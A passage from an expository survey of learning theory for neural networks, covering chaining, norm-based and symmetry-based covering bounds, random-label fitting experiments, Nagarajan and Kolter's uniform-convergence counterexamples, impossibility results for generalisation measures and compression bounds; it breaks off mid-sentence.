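Solving for $M$ gives a bound of the form $\big(\frac Cq\ln\frac1q\big)^d$ when $q$ is small. Haussler's more careful argument removes the inner logarithm:

$$M\;\leq\;e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}{q}\Big)^d.$$

For $q=0.01$ and large $d$, the short proof bounds $\ln M$ by about $8.4d$, and Haussler's proof bounds it by about $6.3d$. The Sauer–Shelah bound on the logarithm of the number of labellings is $14.8d$ when $N$ is a million times $d$, and it grows with $N$.

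A largest possible set of labellings that are all at least $q$ apart is also a cover, as in the ball, because any labelling not within $q$ of the set could be added to it. A class with finite VCdim therefore has covers of size $(C/\varepsilon)^d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of points on which two labellings disagree. This has the same form as the bound $(3R\Lambda/\varepsilon)^W$ for the weight grid.

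Ou and Bölcskei use Mendelson and Vershynin's version for real-valued functions, which replaces VCdim with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points at which the functions can be above or below chosen levels in every combination, with a minimum separation between "above" and "below".

### How chaining removes ln N

For networks, chaining uses successively finer grids $G_1,G_2,\dots$ that approximate every loss to within $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. Each network's loss is then a sum of steps from one grid to the next. There are more of the finer steps, but they are smaller and so fluctuate less from sample to sample.

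Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky include a full proof. A step into $G_k$ has size at most $3\times2^{-k}$, because both of its endpoints are close to the same network. There are at most $|G_k|^2$ such steps if the grids grow in size. By Massart's lemma, these steps contribute at most

$$6\times2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|G_k|}{N}}$$

to the Rademacher complexity. If $|G_k|\leq(C\,2^k)^W$, the sum over all $k$ is

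$$6\sqrt{\frac WN}\;\sum_{k\geq1}2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln C+k\ln2}.$$

The sum is finite and doesn't depend on $N$, because $2^{-k}$ shrinks faster than the square root grows. The expected largest gap is therefore of order $\sqrt{W\ln C/N}$, with no $\ln N$ factor. With Haussler's covers, the same argument gives the $\sqrt{d/N}$ rate stated earlier.

For weight grids, $C = 3R\Lambda$, so chaining removes $\ln N$ but leaves $\ln\Lambda$, which can contain a term proportional to depth. Long and Sedghi take a bound of this type from Giné and Guillou, and observe that the usual chaining argument would give a bound proportional to $R\Lambda$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln(R\Lambda)}$.

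The constants are again large. In the example with 1,000 weights, $C=300$ and the sum over $k$ is 2.66. Including the factor of 2 from symmetrisation, the bound on the expected gap is $32\sqrt{W/N}$. At a million samples this is just over 1, compared with 0.081 for the single grid. Chaining gives the better bound only when $N/W$ exceeds about $10^{1{,}750}$.

### Covers that depend on norms

Limits on the size of a network's weight matrices can also bound the size of a cover. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use such limits to cover the network's outputs on the sample, and the number of weights appears in their bound only inside a logarithm.

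The construction starts from a lemma of Maurey. Roughly, a matrix whose entries are not too large in total is close to an average of $k$ simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry. If one draws the simple matrices at random, with probabilities that make their expected value the original matrix, the error of their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $k$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns there are $2ab$ simple matrices, allowing for signs, and hence at most $(2ab)^k$ averages. The logarithm of the cover size is therefore about $\ln(2ab)/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor that depends on the norms of the matrix and the data.

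They then cover the network one layer at a time. For ReLU networks without biases the result is

$$\ln(\text{cover size})\;\leq\;\frac{\chi^2\ln(2m^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square distance between outputs on the sample, $\chi$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and $m$ is the largest width of the network. The weight matrix of layer $i$ has spectral norm at most $s_i$ and lies within distance $b_i$ of a reference matrix chosen in advance. To compute this distance, take the length of the difference between each unit's incoming weights in the two matrices, then sum over the layer's units.

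At a spacing of $N^{-1/4}$, for example, the logarithm of the cover size is proportional to $\sqrt N$, so the cover size grows like $2^{\sqrt N}$, which is faster than $(cN/d)^d$ for fixed $d$. The gap still goes to zero. Chaining gives a bound of order $\chi/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ times the square root of the two bracketed factors, ignoring logarithms.

Making a network wider therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the bound if the norms stay the same. But the product of norms is no longer inside a logarithm. Long and Sedghi compare the two approaches on networks with $L$ layers of width $D$, where each weight matrix has norm 2 and is at distance 1 from the identity in spectral norm. Their bound is proportional to $DL$, while the norm-based bound is proportional to $2^LL^{3/2}D\ln(DL)$. For ten layers, ignoring constants and the final logarithm, their bound is $10D$ and the norm-based bound is about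 $32{,}000D$.

### Counting functions instead of weights

Different weights can give the same function, so a weight grid contains duplicates. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A hidden layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, and the grid needs to cover only one of them. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) uses this to divide the bound on the cover's size by the product of these factorials across the hidden layers.

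Permutations reduce the logarithm of the grid size only slightly for wide, deep networks. A layer of $n$ units has about $n^2$ weights, and $\ln n!$ is about $n\ln n-n$, so the reduction per weight is about $(\ln n-1)/n$. In the network with ten layers of 100 units, the total reduction is about 3,600 out of 6 million, or 0.06%.

The rescaling of ReLU units described earlier saves more, because it is a continuous symmetry. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use this freedom to fix one weight per hidden unit, which reduces the exponent from $W$ to $W-U$. For weights limited to $[-B,B]$ and a bounded set of inputs, they prove that the covering number is at most

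$$\frac{C}{G}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{W-U},$$

where $G$ is the product of the factorials and $C$ depends on the architecture, the inputs and $B$.

Rescaling and permutations can both shrink the grid greatly in a shallow network. Deng and colleagues consider one hidden layer of 128 units, which can be ordered in $128!$, or about $10^{216}$, ways. With one input, the network has 385 weights, so a plain weight grid at $\varepsilon=0.01$ has $10^{770}$ points, ignoring constants. Rescaling divides this by $10^{256}$ and permutations by another $10^{216}$, leaving about $10^{298}$. In the ten-layer network, by contrast, $U/W$ is only 1%.

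They also prove that any sufficiently smooth transformation of the whole weight space that leaves every function unchanged is a combination of rescaling and permutation. Particular networks can have further redundancy; for example, if a unit is off for every input, its outgoing weights have no effect. But this doesn't lower the exponent for the class, because Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent $W-U$ for any depth and at least two units per hidden layer. For one hidden layer, the factor $1/G$ also appears in the lower bound as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. For deeper networks, they can prove this only if almost every function has a unique set of weights up to rescaling and permutation. It is not known which deep architectures satisfy this condition.

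Rescaling works only for activation functions with a single bend at zero, such as ReLU. If a function has two bends, like one that clips its input to $[-1, 1]$, rescaling the incoming weights changes the distance between the bends. The proved upper bound then has the full exponent $W$.

Ou and Bölcskei track how the cover depends on depth as well as on $\varepsilon$. For networks of width $m$ and depth $L$, both at least 60, with weights of size at most $B\geq1$, the logarithm of the covering number lies between two constant multiples of

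$$m^2L\,\Big(L\ln\big((m+1)B\big)+\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

The factor $m^2L$ is roughly the number of weights. The term proportional to $L$ inside the bracket comes from $\Lambda$ in the weight grid, and since it also appears in the lower bound, a better cover cannot remove it. The proof of the lower bound constructs piecewise linear functions with a number of bends proportional to $m^2L$. The network can set the height at each bend separately, and the range of possible heights is exponential in $L$. But a loss that never exceeds 1 is insensitive to most of this range, so the lower bound doesn't apply directly to classification. The constants in the two bounds also differ by a factor of nearly 3 billion, which Ou and Bölcskei did not try to reduce.

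With no limit on the weights, the covering number is infinite. Ou and Bölcskei get a finite one by truncating the outputs at −1 and 1 and measuring distance by the mean square. They use Mendelson and Vershynin's theorem with a bound on the fat-shattering dimension from VC theory, so the factor of $L$ reappears in the bound.

The table compares the covers by how the logarithm of their size grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

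| Source | Restriction | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | Norms of the weight matrices | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Long and Sedghi | Distance from the initial weights | $W\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | none |
| Ou and Bölcskei | Size of each weight | order $W\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $W\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Ou and Bölcskei | Outputs cut off, weights unlimited | order $WL\ln W\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | none |
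| Deng and colleagues | Size of each weight | $(W-U)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(W-U)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The exponent $W-U$ also limits any learner's worst-case performance. Deng and colleagues consider regression on data generated by a network in the class, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to its outputs. As $N$ grows, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below about $\sigma^2(W-U)/N$ for every network in the class. Least squares achieves this bound to within a factor of order $\ln N$. Both results describe a fixed architecture with a growing sample, so they give no useful figure for a network with more weights than samples.

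## What trained networks reveal about the count

Upper bounds on a network's VC dimension can be far above the true value, so they don't establish that the count is large for practical networks on real data. Training on randomly chosen labels can establish this. If training fits the labels, the network can produce that labelling, so the success rate over many random labellings gives a lower bound on the count.

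### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this experiment on standard image classifiers. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random class and left the training procedure unchanged. The procedure used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

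The five networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. Three fitted all 50,000 random labels, and the other two fitted more than 99%. This took longer than fitting the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set almost perfectly, but this time they classified between 51% and 86% of new images correctly. For the best of them, a small version of the Inception design, the generalisation gap was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. A bound that depends only on the class and $N$ and holds for every distribution must cover both cases, so it can't be below 90%. A bound based on uniform stability has the same limit, because uniform stability, which measures how much one training example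 can affect a learning algorithm's output, doesn't depend on the labels.

One might hope that regularisation, meaning techniques intended to limit overfitting, makes the class much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without regularisation. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, it still fitted 91.2%. Regularisation does improve accuracy on new images, from 60% to 78% when combined with altered copies of the training images. But even 60% is far above the 0.1% that guessing would give. (There was one exception on CIFAR-10, where a small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels.)

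### From random labels to VCdim

Suppose training fits a uniformly random binary labelling of $N$ points with probability $p$. Each of the $2^N$ labellings is equally likely, so the class can produce at least $p\,2^N$ of them on that sample. If the class has VC dimension $d<N/2$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to at most half of the $2^N$ labellings. So if $p>1/2$, the VC dimension is at least $N/2$.

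CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but we can split them into two groups of five and record only which group the network's predicted class belongs to. Random class labels then give random binary labels, and a network that gets every class right also gets every group right.

A single successful run doesn't show that $p$ exceeds 1/2. But if $p$ were below 5%, one attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time, so one success supports $p\geq0.05$ with 95% confidence. That is almost as good. By Hoeffding's inequality, the Sauer–Shelah sum is at least $0.05\times2^N$ only if

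$$d\;\geq\;\frac N2-\sqrt{\frac{N\ln20}{2}},$$

which is about 24,700 for $N=50{,}000$.

Imperfect fits also give a bound. If the network gets at most $k$ of the random labels wrong, the random labelling differs in at most $k$ places from one the network can produce. At most $2^{Nh(k/N)}$ labellings are that close to any given one, where $h$ is the binary entropy. The count is therefore at least $p\,2^{N(1-h(k/N))}$, and the entropy form of the Sauer–Shelah bound turns this into a lower bound on VCdim. The table applies this to the results without regularisation, again with $p=0.05$.

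| Network and dataset | Random labels fitted | Test accuracy with true labels | VCdim at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 24,700 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.82% | 76.1% | 20,900 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 24,700 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 99.34% | 50.5% | 18,000 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 59.8% | 256,000 |

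For the ImageNet network with dropout and weight decay, the same calculation gives about 170,000.

These results rule out the formula $(N/d)^d$ for the small Inception network at $N=50{,}000$, because the formula never exceeds $2^{0.54N}$ for any $d$, and the network can produce at least $0.05\times2^N$ labellings. The ImageNet network can produce about $2^{0.72N}$ labellings, which also exceeds this maximum. With the missing $e$ restored, $(eN/d)^d$ is large enough for the small Inception network only if $d$ is at least about $N/3$.

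At this sample size, a bound based on the VC entropy, which averages over the actual distribution, is as vacuous as one based on the growth function. The inputs were real images, so the count is close to $2^N$ even on a typical sample.

The experiment doesn't show how the count grows at larger $N$. A network that fits 50,000 random labels may be unable to fit 5 million, and if VCdim is finite, the count must eventually grow no faster than a polynomial in $N$. But even if VCdim were only 24,700, the Rademacher bound wouldn't drop below 1 until about 130,000 images, more than twice as many as CIFAR-10 contains. The experiment also doesn't show whether training on *true* labels produces only functions from some much smaller class.

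### Fitting N points with about 2N weights

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2N+n$ weights can fit any labels on any $N$ distinct points in $n$ dimensions. (They write this as $2n+d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.) The network computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^N w_j\,\max(0,\;a\cdot x-b_j).$$

All the units share one vector $a$, chosen so that $a\cdot x$ takes a different value at each sample point. We number the points in increasing order of that value and choose the thresholds so that $b_1$ lies below the first value, $b_2$ between the first and the second, and so on. Only the first unit is on at the first point, so we can set $w_1$ to give the desired output there. The first two units are on at the second point, so with $w_1$ fixed we can set $w_2$ to give the desired output there. Continuing in this way fits every point.

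The VC dimension of this class is therefore at least $(W-n)/2$. For networks of limited width, the experiment can give a much larger lower bound. With 512 hidden units, the construction shatters only 512 points, but the random-label results imply that a network of this width can shatter about 18,000.

### Norm-based bounds that grow with the sample

After these experiments, many researchers looked for properties that distinguish networks trained on true labels from those that memorise random ones. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, for example, used norm-based covers.

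Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with $N$. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one example at a time. They stopped training when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

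The test error fell roughly as $N^{-0.43}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $N^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to $N$. As a result, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$. Ten times the data would cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

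Changing the margin in the bounds didn't fix this. Larger batches did make the bounds behave better, so the growth isn't a universal property of trained networks. It is still a serious problem for the bounds, because the networks trained one example at a time generalised well.

The norms appear inside a logarithm in the weight-grid bound, so this growth would add only a multiple of $\ln N$ per weight, and the bound would still shrink as $N$ increased. But the bound is vacuous for these networks because they have millions of weights and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

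### A linear classifier with harmless noise

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could solve the problem. They constructed a linear example in which even the smallest useful class fails.

Labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt N$, and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance $32/D$. The number of noise coordinates $D$ is much larger than $N$. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. Its weights start at zero and training takes one gradient step, which gives

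$$w_1=2Nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal contributes $2Nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin on any input. On a new input, the noise adds a sum of $N$ dot products of independent noise vectors, which has mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{N/D}$. For $D=1{,}000N$, the standard deviation is about 1, so the margin is about $4\pm1$ and the true error is about 0.00004.

On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's noise vector, whose squared length is about 32, so the margin is about $4+32=36$. If the noise changes sign while the signal and label stay the same, the margin becomes $4-32=-28$ and the classifier gets the altered input wrong. It therefore misclassifies every point of the altered sample $S'$, although it makes almost no mistakes on new data.

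A standard norm-based bound is vacuous here because it exceeds 1 for every $N$. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt N$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. Twice the Rademacher complexity of linear functions with this norm, divided by the margin, is therefore about 1.9 whatever the value of $N$.

### Why a smaller class doesn't help

The obvious remedy is to drop every classifier that training wouldn't output. Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest possible version of this restriction. They first allow a set of unusual samples with total probability at most $\delta$ to be discarded. The class then contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples, and the two-sided bound must hold for every classifier in the class on every remaining sample.

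The normal distribution is symmetric, so reversing the noise in a random sample $S$ gives a copy $S'$ with the same distribution. Each is discarded with probability at most $\delta$, so both remain with probability at least $1-2\delta$. When both remain, the classifier trained on $S$ is in the class, and the bound must also cover its error rate on $S'$, which is 1. Its true error is close to 0, so the bound must be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta\leq1/4$, if $D$ is large enough, the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ but this tightest bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

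Counting labellings leads to the same conclusion. If we reverse the noise of any subset of a sample's points before training, the resulting classifier gets exactly those points wrong on the original sample. There are $2^N$ subsets, so classifiers that training could plausibly output produce all $2^N$ labellings of the sample, even though nearly all of these classifiers have a tiny true error. Discarding a fraction $\delta$ of the samples removes at most a fraction $\delta$ of these labellings on average, so for $\delta\leq1/4$ some sample keeps at least three quarters of its labellings, and VCdim is still at least $N/2$.

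So the count can be as large as possible even when every function in the class has low error on new data. It measures how much the functions differ on the sample, and here those differences hardly affect that error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. The network had to predict which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, a point in 1,000 dimensions came from. As the number of training points $N$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. But when they moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. As in the linear example, the altered sample has the same distribution as the original.

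Plots of the decision boundary show why. The boundary bulges out past both spheres near a training point but runs between them near a typical new point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many small fluctuations around the training data. The result on the spheres supports this conjecture, but the task is artificial and doesn't establish that the effect matters for ordinary images.

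### One-sided bounds and low norms

In these examples, uniform convergence fails because some classifiers have a low true error but a high *training* error on some sample. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) calls this "not a particularly concerning failure mode". It is harmless for a one-sided bound, which limits only the true error minus the training error. If every function in the class has a true error below $\varepsilon$, this difference is below $\varepsilon$ too.

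But that observation doesn't explain anything, since one must already know that all the functions are good. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but argue that existing proof techniques in effect bound both sides.

Zhou and colleagues look for a useful one-sided result in linear regression with squared-error loss. The outputs include random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$. The inputs have a few informative coordinates and a very large number of weak, uninformative ones. Many weight vectors fit the noisy training data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest. The expected loss of this vector approaches $\sigma^2$ as $N$ grows, so fitting the noise adds nothing to the expected loss in the limit.

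Limiting the norm alone isn't enough to prove this, because a ball large enough to contain the shortest exact fit also contains predictors whose generalisation gap grows without limit. The same reversal of the uninformative coordinates shows that two-sided bounds fail for any class. If the outputs are pure noise, a predictor that exactly fits the altered data predicts $-y$ instead of $y$ on the original data. Its training loss on the original data is about $4\sigma^2$, while its true loss is about $\sigma^2$.

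What works is to require both a low norm and an exact fit. This resembles the realisable case, except that here no function has zero true error. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a general version for normally distributed inputs. Set aside a small number of strong directions in the input, and let $\tau$ be the total variance of the rest. Then with high probability, every weight vector of length at most $B$ that fits the training data exactly has an expected loss of at most

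$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\tau}{N},$$

where $\gamma$ goes to 0 under suitable conditions. If the weak directions are numerous enough, the shortest exact fit has length at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{N/\tau}$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. Substituting this for $B$ gives a loss of about

$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\tau/N}\Big)^2,$$

which approaches $\sigma^2$ when $\tau/N$ goes to 0. For example, with $\sigma=1$, $\|w^*\|=1$ and $\tau/N=0.01$, $B$ is about 11 and the bound is about 1.21, ignoring $\gamma$. An exact fit twice as long has a bound of 4.84. The number of weights doesn't appear in these formulas, and having many weak directions actually helps, because the predictor can then fit the noise without making its weights large.

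This is a real but limited success for uniform convergence. The proof relies on normally distributed inputs and a linear model. The constant in $\gamma$ may be as large as 66, so the theorem may apply only with several thousand samples or more. Koehler and colleagues expect the result to hold much more widely but leave this unproven.

### Bounding a simpler substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided bounds but apply them to a different predictor. Let $h$ be the trained function and $Q$ a simpler surrogate, which may be random. The expected generalisation gap of $h$ is the sum of three expected differences:

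- the true error of $h$ minus that of $Q$;
- the generalisation gap of $Q$;
- the training error of $Q$ minus that of $h$.

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the gap of $Q$. A general way to construct $Q$ is to hide part of the training data, redraw it at random from its conditional distribution, and retrain. The true errors of $Q$ and $h$ then have the same expected value, so the first difference is zero in expectation. $Q$ usually has a higher training error than $h$ because it no longer fits the exact sample.

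Their main example uses strings of $b$ bits, where the label says whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned function labels every string correctly, except those outside the sample whose opposite (every bit flipped) is in it. Its true error is at most $N/2^b$. But if we flip every bit in the sample, the learned function gets essentially all of the flipped strings wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails just as in the linear example.

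The surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of each training string. A particular opposite string then causes a mistake only if the redrawn bits match, which happens with probability about $2^{-k}$. For $N=1{,}000$ and $b=40$, the actual gap is below $10^{-9}$, while the bound on the expected gap is vacuous at $k=10$, about 0.007 at $k=20$ and about 0.000005 at $k=30$.

If $Q$ is $h$ itself, or doesn't depend on the data, the decomposition is true but useless. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a natural surrogate sets $w_2$ to zero. The remaining weights, $w_1=2Nu$, are the same for every sample, so uniform convergence is needed only for a single function, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Showing that adding $w_2$ hardly changes the true error still takes a direct calculation with the noise distribution.

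Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression, where their surrogate is the lowest-norm exact fit to the training data with label noise removed. Koehler and colleagues object that this approach doesn't identify low norm as the reason for good generalisation or predict the error of other low-norm exact fits.

### Limits on what any bound can do

The failures so far concern uniform convergence. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) show that if $N\leq d/2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, no estimate of the true error computed from the training sample, the trained function and the class can be accurate for every learner and every realisable distribution.

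The proof compares two learners on $d$ equally likely points that the class shatters. Coin tosses determine the true labels. One learner happens to output the true function whatever the sample is, so its true error is 0. The other picks at random among the functions that fit the sample. A sample of size $N$ leaves out at least $d-N$ of the points, and the second learner gets about half of those wrong, so its true error is about $(d-N)/(2d)$ or more.

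The two learners produce pairs of sample and function with exactly the same distribution, because the true function is a random one that fits the sample. A formula that depends only on the pair gives the same estimate whichever learner produced it. So for at least one of the learners, the estimate is off by at least about $(d-N)/(4d)$ in about half of cases or more. At $N=d/2$ that error is 1/8.

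Gastpar and colleagues' theorem bears on the random-label experiment. If the small Inception network has a VCdim of at least 24,700 on CIFAR-10 images, it shatters some set of 24,700 of those images, and the theorem then applies to samples of up to about 12,000 images drawn from that set. These are ordinary images with arbitrary labels.

An estimate that also uses a full description of the learning algorithm can do better. For example, if a learner always outputs the same function, its training error is an accurate estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between learning well and having a predictable error. They use the example of parity functions, each of which computes whether the number of 1s in a fixed subset of $n$ input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity has a true error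 of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose a learner sees $N<n$ examples and favours a set of $2^N$ parities closed under addition. It does well when the true function is in this set. But in at least 29% of samples, exactly one favoured function fits the labels, whichever parity produced them. The learner then fits the sample perfectly whether or not the true function is in the set. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for some true parity, any estimate of this learner's error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14%. For a similar class with 11 labels instead of two, the estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 40%.

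These theorems imply that a bound can be accurate in every case only if it includes assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm. They don't imply that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in every case may not be necessary, and that it is debatable which published bounds the theorems cover. A held-out test set also avoids the problem, because it adds information that isn't in the formula.

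*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends the question from error rates to the probabilities of other events that depend on the sample. When the event is a classifier's mistake, the paper's definition matches the one Gastpar and colleagues use for a known algorithm, except in how it measures the estimate's error.

### How much of the theory survives

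Researchers still disagree about how much these results damage the theory. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform-convergence bounds, including those based on covers and norms, as vacuous at practical scale. Lawrence Chan's *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026) argues that the random-label experiments ended hope that a simple measure of the whole class would explain generalisation, though Chan admits that the title exaggerates. When asked what would have supported the VC account, Chan said that random labels should have been impossible to fit, or should have taken perhaps 100 times as many training steps.

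One commenter objected that the standard theory already had an answer in 2016, which was to divide a huge class into a sequence of smaller ones and give each its own bound, as in the earlier argument for a union of finite classes. A network trained on true labels might belong to a small class and one trained on random labels to a large one, and the random-label experiments don't rule this out. But someone still has to find the right division, and the MNIST results show that the obvious choice, based on norms, can fail badly. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem also covers two-sided bounds that give each function a different value, so no division would help in their examples.

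Dmitry Vaintrob replied that Chan was treating several kinds of theory as one. Theories of very wide networks, for example, have their own account of generalisation that doesn't use VCdim. Chan partly agreed in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* and became more optimistic about some of that work, but still called both sets of results "genuinely damning" for the older approaches. That judgement seems right for bounds on the whole class, and for norm-based bounds as explanations of the MNIST networks, but it is too strong for uniform convergence in general, given the results for linear regression.

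Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticise the explanations that have replaced the classical one. According to many of these, training prefers "simple" functions among all those that fit the data. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a *class* to a small generalisation gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no such theorem connects the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation, so explanations based on simplicity rely on an unstated assumption about the data. Koehler and colleagues' bound does connect the norm of a single predictor to its error, but only under explicit assumptions about the distribution.

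Another approach does not require a bound to hold for every function that fits the data. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training set, with no further bias from the optimiser. Some of these networks may generalise badly, but they are unlikely to be drawn if they occupy a small enough share of the weight space. Buzaglo and colleagues had earlier shown that such networks generalise when the labels contain no noise, and Harel and colleagues extended this to noisy labels for networks with binary weights. *Deep lifts* considers continuous weights and noisy labels together.

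## Replacing the parameter count with a smaller number

So far the exponent $d$ has been VCdim, the number of weights $W$, or something close to $W$. For most networks these are too large to give a useful bound, so researchers have looked for a smaller number. How useful each proposal is depends on which functions its count covers and whether anyone has proved the count.

### Rounding every weight

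A network with $b$ bits per weight can compute at most $2^{bW}$ functions, so its VCdim is at most $bW$. The bound holds for any depth and activation function, and the count doesn't depend on $N$. But the bound covers only networks with rounded weights, so it gives no guarantee for the original network if rounding changes its predictions.

The natural logarithm of the count is $b\ln2$ per weight. The natural logarithm of $(eN/W)^W$ is $1+\ln(N/W)$ per weight, which grows with $N$ and exceeds $b\ln2$ once $N/W$ exceeds $2^b/e$.

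| Bits per weight | Log of the count, per weight | $N/W$ at which $(eN/W)^W$ overtakes it | $N/W$ at which the finite-class bound drops below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 94 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 24,000 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 22.2 | $1.6\times10^9$ | 11.1 |

For the ten-layer ReLU network with 101,101 weights, the bound drops below 1 at about 1.1 million samples with the 32-bit count, compared with 17 million with the layer-by-layer count.

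Rounding the weights coarsely has the same effect as reducing $d$. At 20 samples per weight, a network with 4-bit weights has about $(eN/d)^d$ possible weight settings with $d=0.62W$, and one with 1-bit weights has about that many with $d=0.11W$.

### A separate bound for each function

The bound for a union of finite classes gave each piece its own share of the failure probability $\delta$, and the same works for single functions. Before seeing the data, give each function $h$ in a countable class a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of $h$ exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta P(h)$ and applying the union bound shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,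 every function satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

One way to choose the weights is to give each function a string of bits, called its codeword, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses starts with a particular $k$-bit codeword with probability $2^{-k}$. It can't start with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the weights. The bound for a function with a $k$-bit codeword then has $k\ln2$ in place of the finite-class bound's $\ln|H|$.

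The class may be infinite, but at most $2^k$ functions have codes of $k$ bits or fewer. So the bound for a function in effect only has to cover the functions that are at least as easy to describe. If we ignore $\delta$, the bound is below 1 when the code is shorter than about $2.9N$ bits, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 35 samples per bit of code.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to use this in practice. One trains a network with any optimiser, then measures its training error and the size of its compressed file. A file of $C$ bits contributes $C\ln2+2\ln C$, where the second term accounts for marking where the file ends. Training doesn't have to take the compression code into account, and the bound still holds if the code is badly chosen, though it will be looser.

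PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to predictors that draw a function at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. Both error rates become averages over $Q$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

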